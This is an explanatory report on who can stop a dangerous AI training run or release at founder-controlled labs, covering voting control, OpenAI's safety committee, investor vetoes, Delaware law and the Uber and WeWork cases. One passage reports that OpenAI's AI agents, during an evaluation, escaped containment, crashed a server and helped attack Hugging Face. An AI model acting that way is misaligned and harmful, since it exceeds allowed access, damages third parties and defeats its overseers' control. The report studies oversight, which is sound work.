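# Who can stop a dangerous training or release decision at a founder-controlled AI lab

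## Who decides inside a lab, and what does founder control change?

An AI lab is a company that trains large AI models and then uses them itself or offers them to others. In some labs, called founder-controlled, the founder or a small group of founders can win any vote of the board of directors or of the shareholders. If press accounts of its terms are right, one such lab is Thinking Machines Lab, started by Mira Murati, a former chief technology officer of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Another is xAI, the developer of the Grok models, which has been part of SpaceX since February 2026. Elon Musk founded both companies and holds more than four fifths of SpaceX's votes.

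Many technology and media companies have had founders with this much control, and a bad decision there mostly costs people who chose to buy the shares. A bad decision about AI could harm people who had no part in the company. OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), addresses risks of "severe harm", meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If a founder who cannot lose a vote wants to train or release a model that carries such a risk, nobody inside the company has the formal power to refuse. Investors, chip and data-centre suppliers, key researchers, insurers, lenders, courts and governments might still stop it. A veto point is anyone among them whose refusal would halt the decision, by legal right or in practice.

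### Where a decision can stop

The earliest chance to stop a dangerous model comes before the training run, the computation, often lasting weeks or months, that produces or improves a model. Refusing at this point prevents the dangerous model from being created, but the decision has to rest on forecasts because the model can't be tested yet. OpenAI's policy partly accounts for this. It sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. A model at the High level significantly expands existing ways of causing severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical level creates a new way of causing severe harm, with no ready precedent, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended computer systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards for these models during development as well, whether or not it plans to release them, and applies the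 same caution to models it forecasts will reach this level.

A lab can also stop a run partway. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. The company kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold for longer. It slowed down because its own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and because early tests suggested that a model called Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI also tightened its monitoring, which now pages the safety, security and research teams if it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The teams should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Staff on call make that decision, in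 less time than a board would need to meet.

Next comes internal deployment, the lab's own use of a model, for instance to write code or run experiments. Outsiders see little of this stage, but a model can do harm during it, and even during testing. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, describes the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in. On June 27, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious agent activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed the evaluations on July 7, and about 700 agents later took part in the attack. OpenAI disclosed its models' role on July 21. Several people had a chance to stop the evaluation without any release decision being involved.

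Release, meaning use by outsiders, has the most formal checks of any stage. If a model runs only on servers the lab controls, the lab can still restrict it, add safeguards or switch it off after release. If the lab publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy them and run the model elsewhere, and neither the lab nor a court can recall the copies. A decision to stop an open-weight model is therefore useful only before publication. Under OpenAI's framework, releasing the weights of a model the company has already assessed can require a new review.

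### Directors, officers and shareholders

In an American corporation, the shareholders elect the directors and vote on a few fundamental matters, such as mergers and amendments to the charter, the company's founding document. The board of directors has authority over the business and ordinarily appoints and dismisses the chief executive, who runs the company day to day with the other officers. Starting a training run or releasing a model is normally part of that daily management, so shareholders don't vote on it, and the board doesn't have to vote on it unless it has reserved the decision for itself.

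Even a lab with elaborate governance may not specify who has the final say. At Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, an independent trust appoints a majority of the directors, while the founders keep 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law who at Anthropic would have the last word on releasing a powerful but dangerous model. Frazier did not think the company's prospectus explicitly required deference to the board.

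A shareholder who objects to a release must persuade enough other shareholders to replace directors, and the new directors must then overrule or replace the chief executive. A director can act more directly, because a board majority can order the officers to stop. A founder can block either process, depending on whether the founder's extra votes are on the board or among the shareholders.

### The chain at OpenAI

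OpenAI has published more than most labs about who approves a model. Staff first test the model and report on its capabilities and the planned safeguards. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders from different departments reviews those reports and recommends what to do, but it cannot block a decision. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members for one-year terms and makes the final decision to deploy, including whether to accept any remaining risk. That person can also decide without the group's participation; OpenAI's framework says the group cannot "filibuster."

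OpenAI's framework required it to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In *Path to Astra* (2026), dated September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was the first model it had placed at that level. According to Not For Private Gain, the company had restarted its largest training run on August 28 without revising the framework to define the standard. OpenAI had put real protections in place, including isolated test environments and stricter network access, but the same people who wanted to continue judged whether those protections were enough.

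The third link is the Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI's board formed in May 2024. In February 2025, OpenAI wrote that the committee could delay a major release until it was satisfied on safety (OpenAI, 2025). At that time, the committee had this power because the board had granted it. The power became more secure in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of those it affects. The nonprofit that had controlled the business kept the power to appoint and remove the new company's directors. California's attorney general, who supervises charities in the state, agreed not to object to the change, on conditions that both sides signed.

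Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit, not the company, so a chief executive who wanted to remove it would need the nonprofit's board. The committee may require protective measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A contract between the company and the nonprofit is to give the committee an effective approval right over the company's actions on safety and security. On those questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit must notify the attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority, and neither party can end the memorandum alone.

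The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its requests for more data had delayed other models. He reported no pushback. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the testimony, notes that the public does not know when or why the committee acted.

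The check also has weaknesses. The explicit power covers only halting a release. Halting training would depend on the broader approval right, and OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security" in that clause. The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has staff dedicated to overseeing the company. For almost a year, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who was not also on the company's board. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a parallel condition that at least two nonprofit directors be off the company's board within a year. The nonprofit added the second, alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in September 2026.

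### How a founder's votes remove the check

If a founder-controlled lab copied this chain but made the safety committee an ordinary committee of its own board, the board that created the committee could also vote to overrule it, replace its members or abolish it. A founder who wins every board vote could do any of these at a single meeting.

A founder can win every board vote by holding a weighted vote, which counts for more than one. If the founder's vote on a board of five equals all the others plus one, the founder wins by 5 to 4 even when every other director objects. Enlarging the board does not help. With *n* directors the founder has *n* of the 2*n* − 1 votes, so on a board of nine the result is 9 to 8.

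The other device applies to shareholder votes. A supervoting share carries more votes than an ordinary one, commonly 10. If only the founder holds such shares, each with *k* votes, and they make up a fraction *f* of all shares, the founder has *kf* votes against 1 − *f* for everyone else. The founder therefore has a majority whenever *f* is greater than 1/(*k* + 1), which is about 9.1% of the equity at 10 votes a share and about 1% at 100.

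These thresholds rise if other people hold supervoting shares as well. If a founding team owns 30% of a company in 100-vote shares and outside investors own the other 70% in ordinary shares, the team has 3,000 votes for every 70 the investors have, which leaves the investors with about 2% of the vote. But one founder acting alone would need a little over 15% of the company, about half of the team's stake, to be sure of winning. The other founders could then have more influence over the outcome than all the investors together.

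A founder with a weighted board vote can outvote the other directors on a decision without replacing them. Supervoting shares instead let the founder choose the directors and replace those who vote against the founder's wishes. They also protect the founder from removal.

### Reported terms and filed terms

Thinking Machines Lab reportedly uses both devices. The Information first reported that Murati would have as many board votes as all the other directors combined, plus one, based on documents the company had shared with potential investors in a round of about $2 billion led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. *The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals* (Garfinkle, 2025) reports that the founding team would also hold shares with 100 times the votes of standard ones. Thinking Machines declined to comment to Garfinkle, and Andreessen Horowitz did not reply. These press reports describe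 deal terms from spring 2025, before the round closed, and the final documents may differ.

The investors Garfinkle interviewed disagreed about whether such a vote is sensible. Greg Sands of Costanoa Ventures saw it as an answer to the known problem that investors gain board seats with each funding round until they can outvote the founder. Nnamdi Okike of 645 Ventures objected that it defeats the purpose of a board, which is to govern major corporate decisions. Justin Stevens of Overlap Holdings said such terms sometimes only formalize the control a founder already has.

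Stevens's point also applies to safety, because taking away directors' votes changes little if they never defy a strong founder. OpenAI's history partly supports this. Its board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, but he was back four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors. Kolter, however, testified that a committee with veto power delayed two models and met no resistance. This suggests that a formal veto, which founder control removes, can work in routine cases even if it might fail in an open fight over who runs the company.

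The evidence is much firmer for SpaceX, because the company had to file its terms with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Its Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry one vote each, and its Class B shares carry 10. orthogonal.info's *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR* (2026) quotes the final prospectus of June 12, 2026, which puts Musk's voting power right after the offering at about 82.4%, or 82.3% if the underwriters bought all the extra shares their option allowed. Other figures in circulation predate that prospectus, including the 79% given in May in Tully's *‘It’s crazy’: SpaceX could set records as the least shareholder-friendly public company* (2026).

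SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed nine days before the final prospectus, describes the rules for electing directors and removing Musk. Class B holders, voting separately, elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which is five seats on the nine-member board that The Star's *Musk cements power in SpaceX IPO* describes. All shareholders vote together on the other four, and Musk decides those too because he holds a majority of the overall vote. Only the Class B holders can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive, and he owns most of the Class B shares. Unlike an ordinary board, which can dismiss its chief executive, the other eight SpaceX directors could not remove him even if they all agreed.

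The directors could in principle vote to halt a Grok release, since the filed terms give Musk control through shares and not through extra votes on the board. But Musk could then replace the five Class B directors. The Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), a letter of protest from an association of pension funds and other large investors, notes that the Class B rights have no time limit. Class B shares generally turn into Class A shares when a holder sells them, so sales by other insiders increase Musk's share of the vote. He would lose control of the board majority only by giving up enough of his own Class B stock. The company's bylaws also make it hard for shareholders to sue.

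### Vetoes, leverage and four tests

With the board and the shareholders unable to refuse, the remaining ways to stop a decision are formal vetoes and leverage. A formal veto is a legal or contractual right to block a decision, such as the one OpenAI's safety committee has over releases. Leverage is the ability to make a decision too damaging to carry out, without any right to block it. The employees and investors who brought Altman back in 2023 had no vote on who should be chief executive, but they used leverage to defeat a board that was acting within its formal powers. Conversely, someone can hold a valid right to block a decision and never learn that it is time to use it.

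Four questions apply to each possible veto point. The first is whether the person would find out about a dangerous run or release while someone could still stop it. The second is what exactly the person could refuse or withdraw, and whether they have a right to do so or only leverage. The third is how quickly they could act, because a veto that takes months can't stop a release planned for next week, and no veto works once the weights are published. The fourth is how the founder could get around the veto, such as by switching suppliers, finding a new investor, replacing the engineer who quit, or changing a rule.

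On the reported terms, an ordinary director at Thinking Machines might know about a dangerous decision and could object at once, but could not stop it because the founder could outvote them. OpenAI's committee has much more power, but it is less certain that it would know about a danger. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee about the earlier failures to contain the agents, and OpenAI itself took a week to realise that its models were behind the attack on Hugging Face. The committee is well placed to act before a release, when the release can wait for its decision, but badly placed to act during a test that goes wrong over a weekend. The company could most easily get around the committee by delaying the release and continuing to use the model internally, where the committee's rights are less clear.

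## What can venture investors refuse, and does any of it cover training or release?

Venture investors can hold formal vetoes that a founder cannot outvote. They usually buy preferred stock, which carries rights that the common stock held by founders and employees lacks. Investors ask for preferred shares and board seats because start-ups are risky (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*). Preferred holders typically get their money back first if someone buys the company. They also have protective provisions, clauses that bar the company from taking listed actions without their consent. Only preferred holders vote on that consent, so a founder's supervoting common shares don't count. Whether investors can stop a training run or a release therefore depends on which actions are listed.

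### The standard list

The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the trade body of American venture investors, publishes model contracts that lawyers commonly use as a starting point. The list below comes from the September 2023 version of its model charter, the *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation*. NVCA's (2025) revised voting agreement still refers to protective provisions in the same section of the charter. Much of the charter's wording is optional, and each company negotiates its own version.

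| Action that needs the preferred holders' consent | Would a training run or release trigger it? |
|---|---|
| Selling, merging or liquidating the company | No |
| Amending the charter or bylaws | No, unless the founder has to change them first |
| Issuing shares that rank equal to or above the preferred stock, or authorizing more shares | Only if the lab sells such shares to pay for the run |
| Issuing digital tokens, such as a cryptocurrency | No |
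| Paying dividends or buying back shares | No |
| Creating or enlarging a share plan for staff | No |
| Borrowing above a set amount, or pledging assets to lenders | Only if the lab borrows to pay for computing |
| Creating a subsidiary that the company does not wholly own | Only if the lab trains the model through a joint venture |
| Changing the number of directors or the votes each one casts | No |

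Nearly all of these items protect the investors' money or their place in the company. The last one would stop a founder from introducing a weighted board vote later, but it doesn't help investors who accepted one when they bought their shares, as Thinking Machines Lab's investors reportedly did.

The token clause comes closest to a veto over a release. It responds to investors' worries about start-ups issuing tokens. A footnote adds that some investors also feared that managers would get around the company's promise by issuing tokens personally, and it suggests binding the managers too. The form of a protective provision therefore doesn't prevent investors from asking for a veto over AI models.

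### Matters that need an investor's director

The April 2024 model investors' rights agreement (NVCA, 2024) has an optional list of decisions that need approval from a director elected by the preferred stockholders. The list includes debt outside the annual budget, material changes to that budget during the year, hiring or dismissing executives, licensing important technology outside the ordinary course of business, and strategic deals above a suggested $1 million. NVCA's October 2025 version omits this list from its covenants, but a company and its investors can still agree to one.

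A founder's weighted vote cannot override such a requirement if the contract specifies approval by the investors' director. If the contract requires only board approval, the founder can provide it alone using the weighted vote. Thinking Machines shows how much control a founder can have over board decisions. According to The Information, Murati's effective veto over the board covers acquisition offers, executive dismissals and executive pay.

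The 2024 list could affect one kind of release, the publication of a model's weights. Publishing weights normally means licensing them to the public, and an investor's director could argue that the license needs approval. The founder would answer that the lab licenses models in the ordinary course of business, which would be a strong argument if the lab had published weights before.

Older versions of the agreement also required approval before the company changed its principal business or entered a new line of business. NVCA replaced those phrases with the budget test because they were ambiguous. A budget is easier to check, but it has little to do with danger, so a risky training run passes the test if it stays within the budget.

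A director chosen by an investor also has less freedom than the investor. Shareholders can generally give or refuse consent in their own economic interest, but directors owe fiduciary duties to the company and all its shareholders, so a director who blocked a training run would have to defend the decision as good for the company.

### What investors get to know

Under NVCA's *Investors' Rights Agreement* (2025), a major investor receives financial statements and the annual budget, and may visit the premises, examine the books and question the officers. The budget could reveal an expensive training run months in advance, but not what the lab expects the model to be able to do. The company may withhold anything it reasonably and in good faith considers a trade secret or confidential. At an AI lab, that could include most results from tests of a model's capabilities.

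Some investors may also send an observer to board meetings. The observer receives the directors' papers but cannot vote, and the company can exclude them from any discussion likely to disclose trade secrets or highly confidential information. Investors waive their right under Delaware law to inspect the company's records, and promise to keep what they learn confidential. They may disclose it where a law or court requires, but the agreement has no exception for voluntarily warning a regulator or the public. The information and observer rights end when the company goes public, so investors in a listed company such as SpaceX would not have them.

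A side letter, a separate contract between the company and one investor, can add to these rights or take them away. For example, NVCA's *Management Rights Letter* (2020) has optional wording that denies a foreign investor control, a board or observer seat, and access to non-public technical information. Such rights can bring an investment under the jurisdiction of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign deals for threats to national security. The 2025 agreement lists involvement in decisions about developing or releasing "critical technology" among the rights of concern. A foreign fund that negotiated a say over dangerous models might therefore trigger a government review.

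### A risky run at a lab with $2 billion

Suppose a lab has raised $2 billion and has $1.5 billion left. Its founder wins every board vote, and its charter limits debt to $200 million. The founder wants to rent $600 million of computing for a training run that several of the lab's researchers consider dangerous.

Investors can't block a training run if the lab pays for it in cash and the board has approved the cost in the annual budget. Under the 2025 model documents, the budget needs only the board's approval, so a founder who controls the board can pass it. Investors might see a line for computing in the budget, but the standard documents don't require anyone to check whether the run is safe.

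If the founder instead buys the chips for $1.2 billion and borrows $800 million of it, the preferred holders can block the loan because it is four times the debt limit. They could also block a guarantee of a data-centre builder's debts, because the model clause treats guarantees as debt. But blocking the loan does not stop the training run. The founder can go back to renting the chips, or lease them, since the model clause has an optional exception for ordinary equipment leases.

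Suppose the training run goes badly and needs another $300 million. If the investors' director has to approve material changes to the budget, the director can refuse the extra money. But by then the lab already has a partly trained model, which might itself be dangerous. A founder who expected trouble could also have asked for a larger budget at the start.

If the lab runs out of money, it may need to sell more preferred stock, and the existing holders can refuse to let new shares rank equal to or above theirs. This veto probably gives them their greatest leverage, but only when the lab needs cash. A founder who has just raised $2 billion may not need any for a year or more.

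Releasing the finished model through the lab's own servers would trigger none of these clauses.

### How courts read these rights

An investor might ask a court to read a general clause broadly, arguing, for example, that a reckless training run threatens the value of the preferred stock. This would probably fail. According to Business Law Today, a magazine for American business lawyers, a company must state the special rights of preferred stock clearly because courts will not infer them. NVCA's charter cites a 2019 Delaware case in which the court found that preferred holders' protective provisions did not apply to a merger that turned their shares into common shares of a new holding company. A court that reads clauses this strictly is unlikely to treat a limit on debt as a right to block training or release on safety grounds.

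A court may not undo what the company did, even if the breach is clear. In *Fletcher v. ION Geophysical* (2010), also cited in the charter, a company had issued promissory notes without a preferred shareholder's required consent. The court declined to cancel the notes, reasoning that money could compensate the investor and that cancellation might make the company insolvent. NVCA's drafters responded with optional wording that makes any unapproved action void from the start.

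That wording works for legal acts such as issuing shares or taking out a loan. But a court cannot void a completed training run or a published model. An investor with a safety veto would therefore need to know about the plan in advance and get a court order before the lab acted.

### Section 122(18) and the Moelis case

Investors could put a new veto in the charter or in a separate contract with the company. Until 2024 the contract was the riskier choice, because Delaware judges could find that it took away too much of the board's authority.

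The Delaware Court of Chancery addressed this problem at an investment bank in *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company* (2024). When the bank went public in 2014, its founder, Ken Moelis, had 96.8% of the votes and an agreement requiring the board to get his approval for major decisions, according to InvestmentNews' *Delaware court kills pension fund's nine-year challenge to Moelis & Company control* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *What's New in the NVCA Model Legal Documents* (2024) explains that the court struck down much of the agreement because only the charter could limit the board's judgment in this way. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, notes that the judge also said such limits might be acceptable as terms of preferred shares.

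Delaware's legislature soon changed the law. Since August 2024, section 122(18) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* has let a company agree with current or prospective shareholders not to take specified actions, or to get approval from "1 or more persons or bodies" before taking them. The contract cannot contradict the company's charter or include anything that Delaware law would forbid in a charter. A lab could apparently promise its investors not to begin certain training runs without the approval of an outside safety panel.

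A founder can use the section too. A lab could promise its founder, as a shareholder, that the board would not halt a training run without the founder's approval. Depending on its terms, such a contract could outlast the founder's voting majority. The directors would still owe fiduciary duties, and Jenner & Block's *Validity of Stockholder Agreements with Delaware Corporations* notes that shareholders can challenge what directors do under these contracts as a breach of duty.

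On January 20, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis decision because the pension fund had sued too late. Saul Ewing's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Key Corporate Governance Ruling* reports that the fund should have sued within three years of the 2014 agreement but waited until 2023. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the agreement's terms were valid. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026) explains that the court also did not rule on section 122(18), which did not apply to cases already in progress.

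The time limit mattered because the court considered the terms voidable rather than void. O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026) write in *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund* that a term is void only if the company had no lawful way to achieve the same thing, and that a void term can be challenged at any time. In *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Holding Claims Regarding Stockholder Agreement Are Time-Barred* (2026), Cooley expects the ruling to make such challenges harder in practice. Someone who invests in a lab several years after its founder signed a control agreement may already be too late to contest it.

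### Money released in stages

Investors can also promise money in stages, called tranches, and pay the later ones only when the company reaches a milestone. In an example from Foley & Lardner's *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates* (2025), an investor pays $5 million of a $10 million round at once and the rest when annual recurring revenue reaches $10 million. Such deals are common in drug development, where milestones follow the stages of regulatory approval, and the firm's lawyers have seen them spread to technology start-ups. NVCA (2025) added standard terms for these deals to its model documents in October. Private labs rarely publish their funding contracts, so outsiders can seldom tell whether a lab's funding depends on a technical milestone.

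A milestone payment can easily speed a lab up. If the next payment depends on a capability score or a product launch, the lab has a reason to train or release before its cash runs out. Mondaq's *Milestone Money* describes ways to soften the effect of a missed deadline, including partial payment, extra time and renegotiation. These would reduce the pressure to rush. A payment that depended on passing an outside safety test might slow a lab down if the lab needed the money. But if the contract lets the board decide whether the lab has reached the milestone, a founder who controls the board can make that decision.

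Investors who withhold money over a danger that the contract does not mention can lose their vetoes, while the founder can look for money elsewhere. Under an optional NVCA term, an investor who fails to pay a promised tranche has its preferred stock converted into common stock, and could therefore lose the protective provisions that came with the preferred stock. The model charter also includes a "pay-to-play" clause, which can do the same to investors who decline to join certain later rounds.

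### What a safety veto would have to say

No standard clause gives investors a veto over training or release, but lawyers could write one. In plain terms, it might read:

> The company and its affiliates will not start a training run above a set amount of computation, use the resulting model internally, release it or publish its weights unless an independent assessor has reported finding no material risk of severe harm or the preferred holders consent. The company will give the assessor 30 days' notice and full access to its tests, and will stop within 24 hours if the assessor withdraws a favourable report. The founder makes the same promises personally. Only the preferred holders may replace the assessor.

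The hardest part is deciding who judges the danger. If the founder does, the clause adds nothing. Investors can be more independent, but they often lack the expertise and have no right to see the relevant tests. An outside assessor could have both the expertise and the access, but before a run begins, even a good one would have only forecasts. The computation threshold is easier to verify, but a lab might stay below it and still produce something dangerous. Foley & Lardner advises using objective, auditable criteria for milestones. The same advice applies here, and "material risk" does not fully meet it.

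The other terms block some obvious ways around the veto. Without the founder's personal promise, a founder with several companies could train the model at another one. Without the rule on silence, the lab could start a run by delaying the assessor's access. After *Fletcher*, the clause should also state that money could not compensate for a breach. That statement would help an investor seeking an urgent court order, though a judge might still disagree with it.

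A larger weakness is that the preferred holders can consent to a dangerous run because they expect it to be profitable. They could also trade their consent for a better price in the next round. The clause could instead make the assessor's refusal final, which section 122(18) seems to permit. But under the usual amendment rules, the company and the holders of most of the preferred stock could later agree to delete the clause.

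Few investors have much reason to ask for a veto over training or release. They compete to get into the most sought-after AI funding rounds, and an investor that demanded a veto could lose the deal to one that didn't. The Information reported that venture firms were giving AI founders more and more control to persuade them to accept investment. An investor might still have a financial reason to care about safety, since a disaster could destroy the value of its stake, but it would bear only a small part of the total harm.

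An investor that also owns part of a rival lab has a stronger motive to ask for a veto over training or release, and the founder has more reason to refuse. NVCA's model agreement expressly allows venture funds to back competing companies. A fund with more money in a rival could use the veto to delay this lab's best model and call the delay a safety measure. Tying the veto to an independent assessor's report would reduce that danger, because the fund could use it only while the report was pending or if the report was unfavourable.

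### What scholars propose

Fan and Nguyen propose amending corporate law to require AI start-ups to have a board-level safety committee, instead of leaving safety to negotiation. A founder could not abolish the committee, but could still overrule it or replace its members unless the law also prevented that.

In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Weiss is sceptical of formal structures in general. He examines arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic that give power to people with no financial stake, and argues that these people can yield to whoever controls the money, computing power or knowledge the company needs, and may understand the technology less well than the founders. His objections also apply to the safety veto, because an assessor might be independent but poorly informed, and investors might consent for fear that the lab would otherwise fail.

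Weiss also doubts that investors in AI companies care only about financial returns. Large technology companies often invest to get early access to new technology or to create markets for their own products, and a company that sells computing power to a lab may want the lab to train more. He advises policymakers to consider how power actually works in each company as well as formal rights. Investors at Uber and WeWork, for instance, forced out founders who had voting control.

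## How did investors force out controlling founders at Uber and WeWork?

Travis Kalanick resigned as chief executive of the ride-hailing company Uber in June 2017, and Adam Neumann stepped down as chief executive of the office-rental company WeWork in September 2019. Both had enough power over their boards to resist, but they gave way to investors who could not formally remove them. The two cases show that investors with leverage can overcome a founder's control, but only after a lot has gone wrong.

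### Kalanick's hold on Uber

Kalanick's control of Uber came from the rules for filling board seats. He had about 10% of the stock and 16% of the votes, while Benchmark, a venture firm, had about 13% and 20%, according to the *Verified Complaint* (2017) in Benchmark's later lawsuit against him. Holders of a majority of one class of common stock chose four of the eight directors, and Kalanick and his allies had that majority. In June 2016 Uber added three seats and gave Kalanick the sole right to fill them, so he and his allies could choose seven of 11 directors.

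Benchmark had agreed to the new seats, and believed that the change would have failed without its votes. It later argued that Kalanick had won its consent by hiding misconduct. When Benchmark agreed, Uber was buying a start-up run by Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had left Google's self-driving car unit, now called Waymo. Uber had hired investigators to find out whether Levandowski had taken Waymo's files. Benchmark alleged that Kalanick knew their interim findings and kept them from the board, which included Benchmark partner Bill Gurley. No court ruled on this allegation, but if it is true, an investor with a director on the board gave up a veto because the founder withheld information.

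Kalanick's legal protection still depended on two other directors. Shortly before his resignation became public, Axios' *Group of Uber investors wants a new CEO* reported that investors had no real legal ability to fire him while Garrett Camp, a founder and the chairman, and Ryan Graves, Uber's first employee, stayed loyal. The next day, Axios' *Uber after Travis* explained that if the board had dismissed him anyway, the three men could effectively have dissolved it.

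### From a blog post to a resignation

On February 19, 2017, Susan Fowler, a former Uber engineer, published a blog post saying that her manager had sexually harassed her and that the company's human resources staff had been indifferent. Uber hired the law firm of Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, to investigate. The same month, Waymo sued Uber for theft of trade secrets. In March, The New York Times revealed that Uber had avoided enforcement by using a tool called Greyball to show officials fake cars in its app. In June, reporters disclosed that an Uber executive had obtained the medical records of a woman raped by her Uber driver in India.

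Kalanick's quick response to Fowler's post briefly convinced Uber's large investors that he would fix the problems, according to people familiar with the matter cited in a Bloomberg reconstruction that TechCentral republished. The later scandals changed the investors' minds. Holder's firm interviewed more than 200 people, and on June 13 Uber published the firm's recommendations. The first was to "review and reallocate the responsibilities of Travis Kalanick". Kalanick went on leave but remained chief executive.

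Gurley had been working for several weeks to remove Kalanick, and spent the following weekend collecting signatures for a letter. On June 20, two other Benchmark partners delivered it to Kalanick at a hotel in Chicago. Benchmark, First Round Capital, Menlo Ventures, Lowercase Capital and Fidelity Investments had signed it. Together they held about 40% of the votes and 28% of the stock, according to the full text in Fortune's *Read the Investor Letter That Gave Uber CEO Travis Kalanick a Kick* (2019). The investors asked Kalanick to resign immediately and permanently, fill two of his three board seats with independent directors, support a board-led search for a successor, and hire a chief financial officer.

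The reporter Mike Isaac said in an interview broadcast by WVTF (2017) that the investors would go public with their demand if Kalanick refused. Kalanick spoke with the two partners for about an hour, considered the demand for most of the day and signed his resignation that evening.

Outsiders don't know exactly why Kalanick agreed to resign. Axios suggested that an ally might have changed sides, or that he realised how hard it would be to recruit staff and raise money after a public show of no confidence. His statement referred to a "difficult moment in my personal life", and his mother had died in May. Another founder under the same pressure might have refused.

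### The fight over Kalanick's board seats

Kalanick kept his voting rights after he resigned. Two days later, he gave up the chief executive's board seat and appointed himself to one of the three seats he controlled. He had promised to add the investors' conditions for the other two seats to the shareholders' voting agreement, but on June 30 he said he was "not ready to sign".

Benchmark sued Kalanick in the Delaware Court of Chancery on August 10 for fraud and breaches of fiduciary duty and contract. It asked the court to cancel the three seats and to stop Kalanick from filling the two empty ones while the case was pending. According to Fortune (2017), his lawyers answered that his work had turned Benchmark's $12 million investment into more than $7 billion. The day after the filing, Fortune (2017) reported that another group of investors had turned on Benchmark.

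The court never decided whether Kalanick had obtained the seats by fraud. On August 30 the judge sent the dispute to arbitration (Korosec 2017, *Lawsuit Against Ex-Uber CEO Travis Kalanick Heads to Arbitration*). The voting agreement required arbitration, and the judge accepted that its arbitration clause might also cover the related change to Uber's charter. He paused the lawsuit rather than dismissing it (iNFOnews, *Investor suit against former Uber CEO moved to arbitration*). A month later, Kalanick filled both empty seats without warning the company.

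An investment by SoftBank, a Japanese technology group, did more to reduce Kalanick's power than the lawsuit did. On October 3, all 11 directors, including Kalanick, voted to eliminate the shares that carried 10 votes each if SoftBank's deal closed. BuzzFeed News' *Uber Searches For Harmony After Board Limits The Power Of Its Former* reported that this would cut Kalanick's share of the votes from 16% to 11%. In return, he kept control of his three board seats, and the board dropped a proposed rule that would have made it harder for him to become chief executive again.

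The deal closed on January 18, 2018. SoftBank and its partners bought about $8 billion of stock from existing shareholders and put $1.25 billion of new money into Uber (Newcomer, 2018, *Uber completes sale of $9.3 billion in stock to SoftBank-led group*). Uber enlarged its board from 11 seats to 17. Kalanick sold nearly a third of his stake for about $1.4 billion and remained a director (Fortune, 2018, *SoftBank is Now the Largest Stakeholder in Uber as Deal Closes*). Benchmark then permanently dropped its suit. Kalanick and the investors who had fought him all had a financial reason to accept the new voting rules.

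### Neumann's votes and WeWork's need for cash

Neumann started from a stronger legal position than Kalanick because he did not need allies to win a shareholder vote. WeWork told investors in its prospectus, filed in mid-August 2019, that his shares carried 20 votes each and that he could decide any shareholder vote, including the election of directors (quoted in Fortune, 2019). The board could vote to fire him, but he could replace the board, as the governance scholar Charles Elson explained to Florian (2019) in *One Bright Spot in the WeWork Debacle*.

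Adam Neumann had strong legal rights over WeWork, but the company's finances were weak. It had lost $2.9 billion in three years and another $690 million in the first half of 2019 (Turner and Tan 2019, *WeWork Cuts Power of Founder Adam Neumann to Get Its IPO Back*). It had also arranged $6 billion of debt that it could draw only if it listed its shares by the end of the year (Davis 2019, *WeWork CEO Adam Neumann Stepping Down*). The prospectus put off investors by disclosing that WeWork rented buildings from Neumann and had lent him money, and that his wife would help pick his successor if he died. SoftBank had valued WeWork at $47 billion in January, but by September some estimates were as low as $10 billion.

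On September 13, WeWork tried to save the listing by cutting Neumann's votes from 20 a share to 10, but this changed little. He reportedly owned about a quarter of the company. If nobody else had held high-vote shares, a quarter of the stock would have given him 87% of the votes at 20 votes a share and 77% at 10. To end his majority, WeWork would have had to cut his votes to three a share, which would have left him with exactly half.

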